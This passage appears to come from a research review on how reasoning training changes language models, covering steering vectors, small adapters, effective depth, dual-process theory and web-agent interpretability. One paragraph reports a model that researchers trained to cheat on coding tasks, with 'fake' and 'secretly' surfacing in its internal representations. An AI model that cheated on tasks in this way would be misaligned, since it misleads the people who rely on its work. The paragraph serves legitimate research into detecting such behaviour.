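For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which started from the same base model and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, so it recovered 20.7/34.7, or about 60% of the gap. These are the MATH500 results for all nine pairs:

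| Trained model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 6% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 1% | 13% |
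| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 18% | 13% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 14% | 23% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but their figures average 11% only over the first two sets and about 8% over all three.

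They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation changes the mechanisms or adds new ones. This narrows the hypothesis considerably. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train reasoning models, and QwQ-32B, the only model here trained that way, behaved like the distilled models. Ward and colleagues also found their backtracking direction in the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, so a shared direction evidently doesn't guarantee that steering can restore the rest of the ability.

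On the harder problems, steering accounts for a smaller share of the gains from reinforcement learning as models get larger, leaving about half of the larger models' gains unexplained. On MATH500, recovery fell from 95% in the smallest model to 50% and 60% in the two largest. It fell from 107% to 49% on the third set of problems, but the easier GSM8K problems showed no such decline. The 95% figure for the smallest model represents an improvement of only 9 percentage points.

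### Does steering import what training taught?

The hybrid depends heavily on the trained model, which runs alongside the base model at every token and determines when to intervene. The vectors are also fitted to the trained model's choices, so they could supply something the base model lacked.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that a handful of vectors, applied to a small share of tokens, can't carry enough information to spell out correct answers. This argument is persuasive for answers, because choosing one of 15 categories conveys at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, whereas choosing freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would convey about 17. But a vector fitted to many examples could still supply a habit, such as checking a sum, without containing any answers. The steered tokens are also the ones on which the two models disagree, so they may determine whether a solution succeeds. Steering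 5–12% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution means 50 to 120 interventions.

Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning show that the content of the vectors matters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced the recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger model and nothing in the smaller one. These controls rule out the possibility that disturbing the network is generally beneficial, but they can't show where the useful content came from.

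The same procedure recovered little of the distilled models' improvement, which is some evidence that the fitted vectors do not import skills. If they could import any skill, they should have worked on the distilled models too. However, reinforcement learning may have changed its models less than distillation did, and a smaller change would be easier to reproduce with a few vectors, whether it consisted of better timing or new skills.

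The experiment also provides little evidence about long deliberation, because it limited every model to 2,048 tokens per answer, about half the average length of the chains in the *Thought Anchors* study.

### How small a change is enough?

Another approach is to restrict how much training can alter and see how much reasoning it still produces. In Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, the researchers froze Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained a small adapter alongside each of its weight matrices. For an input x and a frozen matrix W, the result is

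output = Wx + (a · x)b

Training sets only the vectors a and b. The adapter multiplies b by a · x, a single number that measures how strongly the input points along a, and adds the result to the output. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, but its adapter would contain only 2,000. The model has 64 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so the adapter's activity at one token consists of 448 numbers. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

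The researchers trained the adapter on 1,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1 and compared it with ordinary training of all the weights on the same chains:

| Test | Before | Adapter only | All weights | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

An adapter this small has little room to store new knowledge, so most of the reasoning ability probably comes from the original network. But a few parameters can create a new link between existing representations, such as the one that backtracking in Llama seems to need. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so the result concerns what reasoning training adds to such a model, not to a base model.

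This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms. Like the distilled models, the adapter learned from R1's chains, yet it recovered most of the gap, whereas steering recovered only about 15% on MATH500 for a distilled model of the same size. The adapter can act in every layer and at every token, while the hybrid occasionally adds one vector at one layer. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their low scores for distilled models may reflect the limits of their vectors. But 1,000 chains is a small training set, and Ward, Riechers and Shai expect that models with more training contain circuits that their model lacks.

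The adapter's individual signals were often interpretable. For example, one responded to "Wait" and others to mathematical symbols. Attempts to steer the model with these signals were inconclusive. The signals had to be amplified to more than 50 times their normal strength to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack.

The adapter learned by imitation, but the survey by Hu and colleagues describes a similar result for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues found that the strongest component of the weight change accounted for almost all the gain in reasoning.

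### New attention heads

Changing only a few parameters could still bring many parts of the network into use. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) tracked which attention heads took part in reasoning as training progressed. Park and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to a model's output and kept the strongest connections as a circuit. They called a head "emergent" if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

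Researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one by SFT and one by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1-Zero. Under SFT, many attention heads emerged, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most remained to the end. Under GRPO, fewer emerged, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts how a network uses its existing parts.

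On Llama 3.2 1B, however, GRPO activated many new heads after step 500, a pattern closer to SFT's. Park and colleagues suggest that the weaker starting model had to build broader skills. If so, the change depends on what the base model can already do as well as on the training method. In the main Qwen experiment, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also 40 times lower for GRPO than for SFT. That could leave fewer new heads, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO on Llama used an even lower rate and still activated many.

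It is also uncertain whether these heads carry out reasoning. The researchers built the circuits by contrasting openings typical of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings typical of the original model, so some of the heads may reflect style. Disabling the heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

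### More text, not more layers

Reasoning training might also make each forward pass do more sequential work. Researchers measure this with effective depth, the number of layers that add substantially new content before the remaining layers mostly refine it. The idea comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025).

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the stream already contains. A negative value means the layer is erasing something, and a positive value means it is strengthening what is there. The effective depth is the layer where the average turns from negative to positive. On grade-school mathematics, this was layer 46 in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B and layer 42 in the version distilled from R1.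 On AIME problems, it was layer 46 in both.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no significant increase in effective depth after distillation across four model sizes. The models also did not use noticeably more layers on harder problems. The researchers infer that reasoning models improve by working over longer text. Csordás and colleagues did find signs of deeper computation in one comparison with a base model, but only in the last one or two tokens before the answer.

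The inference is plausible, but it works by elimination, and a model could instead do more useful work in the same number of layers. The measures can also be erratic. By one measure, the effective depth of the smallest distilled model on grade-school mathematics was layer 1, compared with layer 22 for its base model. The comparison included only distilled reasoning models, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects depth.

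### What enters the J-space after training

The J-space, the set of representations that a model is ready to put into words, already exists in a base model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a commercial Claude model with its base model and finds that later training changes what enters this space and when.

In one example, a user writes that they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain is gone. While the trained model was still reading that sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safely" and "safe". For the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses. When users mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the trained model than in the base model before the reply began. Both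 models wrote similar replies, but the base model tended to represent the reaction only once the reply had started.

A base model has to predict the user's next words, while the trained model mainly has to prepare a reply. The researchers suggest that training therefore frees the activations on the user's message to be used for the Assistant, the character the model replies as.

The trained model also showed signs of monitoring its own output. When it played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. In another test, the researchers told both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of trials in the trained model and 17% in the base model. These words never appeared when the models were told to think about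 the concept. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, since they haven't shown that the failure itself caused the words to appear.

A model can monitor its answer without revising it. On questions of preference, such as animal welfare versus cheap food, the researchers made the model begin its answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model still defended the option in 88% of cases. When the forced opening contained a factual error or attributed an implausible preference to someone else, the model defended it only 3% of the time.

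The comparison spans all of post-training, so it can't show whether SFT, RLVR or RLHF produced these differences. A comparison by stage is available for a model that researchers deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were essentially absent from the original model's J-space at the start of a reply. They were common after SFT on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made them more common, and RLHF for safety partly reduced them. No one has shown that self-monitoring also appears during SFT and that reinforcement learning then strengthens it.

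### What would refute the hypothesis?

The evidence best supports a limited version of the hypothesis, in which reinforcement learning alone, applied to an already fairly capable base model, mostly improves how the model uses its existing parts. Researchers could test this directly by learning the steering vectors only from text the base model wrote, such as the occasional solution in which it checks its work, and using the trained model only to decide when to apply them. If the hybrid still recovered most of the gap, importing would no longer be a good explanation. If it recovered almost nothing while vectors fitted to the trained model still worked, the content of those vectors probably came from training.

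To refute even the limited version, researchers would need to identify a step in a model trained only by reinforcement learning and show by activation patching that the model's answers depend on it. They would then need to try vectors and short prompts derived from the base model and find that none they tried makes the base model perform the step. As a control, the same methods should succeed on steps that the base model is known to perform. Otherwise, the failure could be due to the vectors and would not refute the hypothesis.

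The labels also need to be verified. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ma and colleagues warn that many supposed reasoning features found with sparse autoencoders may only track the wording of a chain of thought. If so, a category called "checking" could just group sentences that sound like checking.

The open models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the tests are mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues found that their categories were biased towards mathematics, with some devoted to numerical calculation. An agent also has to reconsider when a web page or tool returns something unexpected, but none of the steering or adapter experiments included that kind of feedback.

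## Are fast and deliberate processing two modes or one scale?

Reasoning training makes a model deliberate more. This could mean that the model has two distinct kinds of processing and uses the deliberate kind more often, or that it has only one kind and does more of it. Psychologists have long debated the same question about people.

### Features that come apart

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. They mainly argue that the features said to separate System 1 from System 2, such as speed, effort and awareness, don't reliably occur together. For example, a driver who brakes for a child reacts fast but is aware of braking. If these features can vary separately, they may not mark out two systems.

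Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, accept the observation but deny that it refutes their view. They define two types of processing by a few features. Type 1 processing runs autonomously and doesn't need working memory. Type 2 needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from what they believe to be true. Speed, awareness and correctness often accompany one type or the other, but they don't define it. Both psychologists have dropped the labels System 1 and System 2 because the labels wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems.

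They also distinguish types from modes. They use "mode" to mean a style of Type 2 thinking, and styles can lie on a continuum. AI researchers tend to use "mode" for one side of a two-way switch, so the same word can imply either a scale or two separate settings.

In Evans and Stanovich's theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. Some critics think one process is enough. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their theory ends up close to the single-process account it opposes.

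The features traditionally used to distinguish the two systems don't always occur together in language models either. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, likens ordinary language models to System 1 because they rely on quick heuristics, whereas Roitman assigns them to System 2. Each classification is based on a different feature from the traditional list. Defining deliberate processing by intermediate results that the model keeps and uses is closer to Evans and Stanovich's approach, because that definition doesn't include speed.

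If fast and deliberate processing are two distinct types, stopping a model from keeping intermediate results should make it fail at some tasks but not others, however long its outputs are. Removing the contents of the J-space had roughly this effect. If there is one scale, the model's behaviour should be predictable from a single quantity, such as the amount of computation, and should change smoothly as that quantity rises.

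### A vector for thinking speed

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, found something that looks like a scale. They collected a short and a long response from a reasoning model to each of many mathematics problems. They fed the opening part of each response back into the model and recorded the activation at the last token. Then they took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction v is the thinking-speed vector, with one version for each layer. During generation, they add it at every token:

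new h = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards short responses and a negative α towards long ones. The researchers tested four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming problems. The steps became terser and more direct as α rose, and the models checked their work and backtracked more as it fell below zero.

Steering models toward faster thinking lowered accuracy, but by less than cutting the chain of thought short. With α between 4 and 16, steered models scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on average than models that had to answer early after a similar number of tokens. Steering toward slower thinking raised accuracy only slightly, by 0.5 points at α = −2, 1.5 at α = −4 and 1.2 at α = −6, so the strongest steering did not give the largest gain.

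The same study found something that looks like a switch. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 100 shortest chains from a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 260 tokens and typically opened with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and opened with "Okay" or "Alright". When the researchers forced the chain to start with "To", the average token count across four benchmarks fell by a factor of 5.4 for this model and 3.3 for a 32-billion-parameter model. On the reasoning-intensive tasks, the two models kept 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy, respectively.

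So the effect was gradual when the researchers varied α and abrupt when they changed one word. But the average length can change gradually even if every response is either short or long. If steering made 10% of responses 24,400 tokens long and left the rest at 260, the average would be about 2,700 tokens, and at 50% it would be about 12,300. Lin and colleagues' sample responses change style gradually, which counts against a pure switch, but the spread of lengths at each α would be better evidence.

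The single direction doesn't establish whether fast and deliberate processing are two modes or one scale, either. Principal component analysis returns a leading direction for any contrast, whether the two sides differ in kind or in degree. Researchers could contrast French text with English text and steer along the resulting direction, even though the two languages differ in kind.

A further problem is that both ends of the scale can be deliberate in the sense used here. Lin and colleagues describe the short responses as ordinary chains of thought, which work through the problem in a straight line, and these chains can contain intermediate results that the model uses. Evans and Stanovich would probably call the two ends modes of Type 2 thinking, and their theory already allows modes to form a continuum. To test for two types, researchers would have to change a stored intermediate result at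 each value of α and check whether the answer changed accordingly.

### The bat and the ball

Psychologists often use problems with a tempting wrong answer to tell the two kinds of thinking apart. In the bat-and-ball problem, if the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, and the total of $1.10 gives

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 gives the tempting answer of ten cents, and halving that gives the correct answer. New versions are therefore easy to write. For example, if a racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.60 together and the racket costs $2.00 more than the shuttlecock, the tempting answer for the shuttlecock's price is 60 cents and the correct one is 30 cents.

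Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that errors like GPT-3's on the original problem became more common as early language models got larger, then largely disappeared with the first ChatGPT models. Those models often wrote out their working, but they stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from doing so. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model deliberated in writing. The model may have calculated the answer without writing out the steps, or remembered it because the puzzle is famous.

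Before their grocery-shop experiment, Halimeh and colleagues ran a check that dealt with the risk of models recalling memorised answers. They asked six current models to count how often a letter appears in a word. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning, and most of the gain came from made-up words, whose letter counts a model can't have memorised. The check shows that the reasoning setting matters when a task needs intermediate steps. It is weaker evidence that the setting matters for choosing between two brands of pasta, which a model can do in one step.

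### Nudges that pull in opposite directions

Halimeh and colleagues express the opposite effects of reasoning in the shop as odds. Without reasoning, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time, which is odds of about 11.5 to 1. With reasoning, they kept it 86% of the time, or about 6 to 1, so reasoning roughly halved the odds. It multiplied the odds of following the customer-satisfaction notice by about 1.7.

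The effects of the two nudges also varied with model size. Preselection had a stronger effect on the smaller models, multiplying the odds of choosing the target by about 16, compared with 5 for the flagship models. The notice had a stronger effect on the flagships, multiplying the odds by about 108, compared with 18 for the smaller models. These figures are less certain than they look because the two Claude models chose the target every time in some conditions, so their effect sizes depend partly on the statistical assumptions. The researchers hadn't predicted the pattern by size and treat it as exploratory.

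One process would be enough to produce opposite effects. Suppose the only thing that varies is how much an agent uses the information on the page. An agent that uses more of it will compare the products and sometimes drop the preselected one, and it will also give more weight to a satisfaction rating.

The experiment can't rule this out because it had only two reasoning settings. A test with several levels between them could show whether the two effects change together and whether either changes suddenly. Using a notice that a careful shopper ought to ignore would also help. The user in the experiment stated no preferences, so choosing the product with the most satisfied customers was arguably sensible.

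The agents responded more to both nudges than people did in the study that Halimeh and colleagues adapted. In that study, how much people liked effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference. Turning the models' reasoning on and off had a clearer effect, but that compares two settings of one model rather than people with different dispositions.

### What a slow answer adds

More reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, measure this by asking a model each question in two ways. In the fast condition it answers at once. In the slow condition it gives an initial answer and then writes a chain of thought that can change it. The researchers attribute accuracy in the fast condition to knowledge, and the change in accuracy to reasoning:

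change in accuracy = r_c × (1 − A_fast) − r_o × A_fast

A_fast is the share of fast answers that are right. The correction rate r_c is the share of wrong fast answers that become right, and the overthinking rate r_o is the share of right fast answers that become wrong. Qwen 1.5B, the smallest Qwen model they tested, got 53.9% right at first, so the change was

0.299 × 0.461 − 0.328 × 0.539 = 0.138 − 0.177 = −0.039

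Reasoning made it about four percentage points worse. These are the results for four of the 15 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Correction rate | Overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 5.5% |

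Larger Qwen models overturned far fewer right answers than smaller ones but corrected wrong answers at a similar rate. Yang and colleagues say that scale makes reasoning much more "prudent" and only modestly more "intelligent". QwQ 32B, the model in the table trained specifically for reasoning, differs from Qwen 32B mostly in how often it corrects wrong answers. This suggests that size and reasoning training improve different things, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

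The benefit also depended on the subject. Averaged over the 15 models, slow answers gained 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lost 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. A model can use a chain of thought to work through a calculation, but not to recall a treaty date it never learned.

Some of what the method counts as overthinking may be luck. A model that guesses at random both times on questions with four options will "correct" 25% of its wrong answers and "overthink" 75% of its right ones, and its accuracy won't change. Llama 1B, whose fast accuracy was only 35.1%, overturned 52.6% of its right answers. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Researchers could estimate how many by collecting two fast answers to each question and counting how often they disagree.

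The labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" also oversimplify. A model can combine two facts within a single forward pass, so a fast answer can include reasoning that is not written out. Yang and colleagues report that knowledge resides mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. This is weak evidence for two types of processing, because a network has to retrieve a fact before using it, and even a single process would tend to show this order.

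### Too little effort on the hardest problems

If deliberation comes in amounts, something has to set the amount. Difficulty is the obvious candidate, but models don't always spend more on harder problems. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), at Apple, showed this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has

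2^n − 1 moves

As the puzzles became harder, reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Close to the point where their accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter although the models had many tokens left, so they apparently reasoned too little. They reasoned too much on easy puzzles, where they often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed much of the collapse on the test. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles were too long to write out, and some models wrote that they were stopping for this reason. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models could produce one for 15 disks.

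The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive where it applies, but the one about length is only partly convincing. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, far beyond the 64,000-token limit. But accuracy had already collapsed by ten disks, which require only 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens. Occasional errors could explain some of this collapse. Even if a model understood the puzzle perfectly, getting each move right 99.9% of the time would let it complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time (0.999^1023).

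Neither slips nor token limits explain why the chains became shorter. One possibility is that training rarely rewarded very long attempts, so the models learned to stop early. Another is that the models recognised the pattern and so did not list every move. In either case, the amount of deliberation would be a learned habit that increases with difficulty only within a familiar range. The models date from early 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

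### Signals for slowing down

Researchers can also adjust how much a model deliberates by steering it. Lin and colleagues compare next-token predictions decoded from early and later layers. Where the predictions differ a lot, the researchers treat the reasoning as difficult and steer the model to slow down, and they speed it up elsewhere. On average, this raised accuracy by 1.3% and cut token use by 8.6%.

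Another possible signal is the model's confidence. Bailo tested it on 600 labelled decisions from the game Doom, this time with the game paused. One small decision model chose the labelled action 56% of the time. When a reasoning model took over the 30% of decisions in which the small model was least confident, the combination reached 75%, compared with 69% for the reasoning model alone. For two other small models with slightly higher accuracy, handing over the least confident decisions worked no better than handing over random ones, because their confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers.

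The 75% is biased upward because Bailo picked the model and the 30% after seeing the results. When Bailo made those choices on separate games, handing over by confidence beat handing over at random by 13 percentage points, or 8 when the options appeared in shuffled order. The best small model's confidence also varied with the kind of situation, high in fights and low near exits, but within each kind it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This coarse signal was still useful because the model's accuracy varied so much between situations.

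### Learning when to stop and act

The paused test leaves out the effect of delay. In live play, Bailo's best-equipped agents acted on plans based on a view of the game that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) train an agent to account for this delay and choose for itself when to stop reasoning.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and two simple games. In Frogger, the agent crosses a road full of moving cars. In Snake, it collects objects without hitting obstacles. The game advances each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. If the game updates every 50 tokens, the cars move four times while the model writes a 200-token chain of reasoning.

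The training uses GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same game, with three changes:

1. The agent practises in games that keep moving while it reasons.
2. Each new state of the game enters its context in the middle of its reasoning, so it can revise a plan before acting.
3. The time between updates starts at 1,600 tokens and shrinks during training.

An agent trained without time pressure earned an average reward of 0.02 out of 1 on familiar Snake tasks at the fastest speed. The first change raised this to 0.55, the second to 0.60 and the third to 0.85.

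The researchers also tested the agents on a Frogger task that was new to them, in which the frog had to cross the road and return:

| How the agent learned | Won, update every 400 tokens | Won, every 50 tokens | Too slow, every 50 tokens | Wrong move, every 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for each move | 49% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forced to move before each update | 97% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
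| Chooses when to move | 95% | 69% | 19% | 12% |

A fixed limit on reasoning worked well in the slow game and badly in the fast one, where the agent often had to move before it had worked out a safe route. The agent that could choose how much to reason made both kinds of error, but far fewer in total. An agent trained to move without any reasoning did worse than both on familiar tasks, so some reasoning was worth the time even at high speed.

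Schneider and colleagues' agent also did much better than a design that runs a fast and a slow process side by side. This doesn't show that one model is better than two modules, because the slow process in the two-process design came from the agent that had learned in a game that waits for it to act. The experiments also used only one small model and two games, and measured time in tokens rather than seconds.

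An agent that wins more games may have learned either to switch between moving almost at once and reasoning at length, or to adjust its reasoning by small amounts to suit the traffic. Counting the tokens before each move would help to tell these apart, since a switch should produce two clusters with little between them. Two clusters would show only that the reasoning comes in two lengths, so researchers would still have to check whether the short passages contained an intermediate result, such as a gap in the traffic two lanes ahead, and whether changing that result changed the move.

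## How can an agent's plan be explained across many steps?

An agent that books a train may take 30 actions, and each action changes what it sees next. If it buys a ticket for the wrong day, the mistake may lie in the final click or in an action 20 steps earlier. Researchers developed most tools for looking inside a network by studying single predictions, where this problem doesn't arise. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that these tools rest on three assumptions that don't hold for agents.

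### Three assumptions that agents break

Methods such as activation patching assume that the cause of a behaviour is localised in a few components or token positions within one step. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a researcher can see that "keys" makes the verb plural, swap it for "key", and look for the attention heads through which the swap affects the verb. But an agent's click may depend on the request, the page, the available buttons and all its earlier actions. There is often no obvious word to swap, and many components may each contribute a little.

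The methods also rely on a stable input. Patching needs two runs that differ in one respect, but an agent's context grows and its page changes after every action, so two runs that begin with different clicks soon have little in common. An agent can also make a wrong decision and then complete several steps without trouble before the consequences appear, so researchers who analyse the step where the failure becomes visible may miss the decision that caused it.

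Finally, the methods treat the network as a closed system. Suppose the booking agent clicks "Pay" on two days with identical activations, but on the second day someone else has just bought the last seat. Only the first attempt succeeds, and nothing inside the network explains the difference.

Aghzal and colleagues use these assumptions to separate two levels of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model gets the output itself wrong. One agent, asked about attractions in Hong Kong, picks a suitable link but leaves out a closing bracket, so the command doesn't work. Existing tools can often handle such errors. In a trajectory-level failure, each action may be well formed, but the model has made the wrong decision about what to do. Another agent has to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com, but it searches Google and clicks through to Wikipedia. The researchers accept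 that some failures fall between the two levels.

### Web agents that invent buttons

The paper's main example is an agent that tries to use parts of a web page that don't exist. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and attempted tasks on live websites. At each page it received a list of possible actions and an instruction, in capitals, to choose only from the list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions (about 675) were not on the list.

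Many of these invented actions made sense as part of a strategy. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The page had no such box, but clicking "Shop" would have been a valid step. The logit lens, which shows the word an intermediate layer would predict, revealed the same pattern more widely. In the last quarter of the network, invented actions converged on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", while valid ones converged on words from the page.

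The researchers treat this as a trajectory-level failure because the model is pursuing a strategy that the page doesn't allow. That classification is debatable, since a program can detect an invented button by comparing one action with one list, and could prevent the error by accepting only listed actions. All but one of the analyses also treat each action separately, so they don't follow a plan across steps.

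Earlier work had traced some hallucinations to MLPs whose output outweighs that of the attention heads. To look for responsible components here, Aghzal and colleagues multiplied the MLP output of one layer at a time by ten, and added noise to one attention head at a time. Most of these changes did little. When a change did make the model invent something, the result was often a broken string of characters and not a plausible button. They then changed several components together, and separately tried steering with the direction that a probe had learned:

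| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the attention heads' output in layer 22, halve the MLPs' in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, with the heads in layer 27 also tripled | 5.9% | 21.7% |
| Steer at layer 17 as the model starts to name the page element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, with the action list in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

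The 8.9% is the best result from more than 40 combinations of components, so it is probably a little too high. On the full set of actions, those rates would amount to correcting about 60 of the 675 invented actions and spoiling about 33 of the 1,396 valid ones.

Steering did far better, which complicates the claim that existing tools fall short. Adding a single vector at one layer and one position removed most of the invented actions. However, every fix rate for the original format is a multiple of 1/41 (85.4% is 35/41), so the test probably included only 41 invented actions. The vector's strength also needed careful tuning, since doubling it broke 97% of the valid actions. An action counts as fixed if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

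It is also unclear what the vector changes, so steering controls the behaviour without explaining it. The vector may make the model give up its plan to search, or it may only make the model copy more closely from the list. The result was weaker when a numbered list replaced the structured code, which suggests that the vector is partly tied to the list's layout.

### When does the model commit itself?

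The probe behind the steering vector predicted from the model's activations whether an action would be invented. Even at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe reached an AUC of 0.80. This means it would rate a randomly chosen invented action as riskier than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probe doesn't establish Aghzal and colleagues' inference that the model has already committed to the invented action. The model probably invents actions more often on some pages, for instance because they lack a search box, and a probe that recognised such pages would also score well.

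Activation patching gives some causal evidence that the action list influences what the model invents. In cases where the model had invented something beginning with "Search", the researchers added noise to different parts of the input. Noise in the action list cut the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. They then restored the original activations one layer and position at a time, and the largest recovery was 0.36, at layer 27.

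The list influences the invention, but patching doesn't show which of the list's properties matters. In a standard test of factual recall, by contrast, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the answer from Paris to Rome, which shows what the patched words contribute. The recovery of 0.36 is also weak evidence of where the decision forms. Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers (numbering starts at zero), and the model appears to predict the word from the restored activation, so restoring it comes close to restoring the finished prediction.

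In the one experiment that follows the agent over several steps, the researchers tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the model's chosen action from the list and running the model again. The model invented an action in 38% of cases and, according to Aghzal and colleagues' project page, picked another valid one in the remaining 62%. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same page element only 28% of the time, and their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The researchers describe this as cascading divergence, although the overlap rose to 0.63 and then 0.67 over the next two steps.

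### Does one small model support the general claim?

The researchers say they meant the web agent to illustrate the problem, and acknowledge that they studied one model on one kind of task. That model ignored a capitalised instruction a third of the time, so it may fail for reasons that stronger models don't share. The researchers cite their own earlier work, in which frontier models also invented page elements, but that work doesn't show that the same mechanism is responsible.

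Two of the three assumptions fail for any agent, whatever model it uses, because its context changes as it acts and its success depends partly on the outside world. Both problems have partial remedies. Researchers can freeze the text at a given step and patch it like any other prompt. They can also change one item on a saved copy of a web page, which gives them a matched pair and keeps the website from changing between runs.

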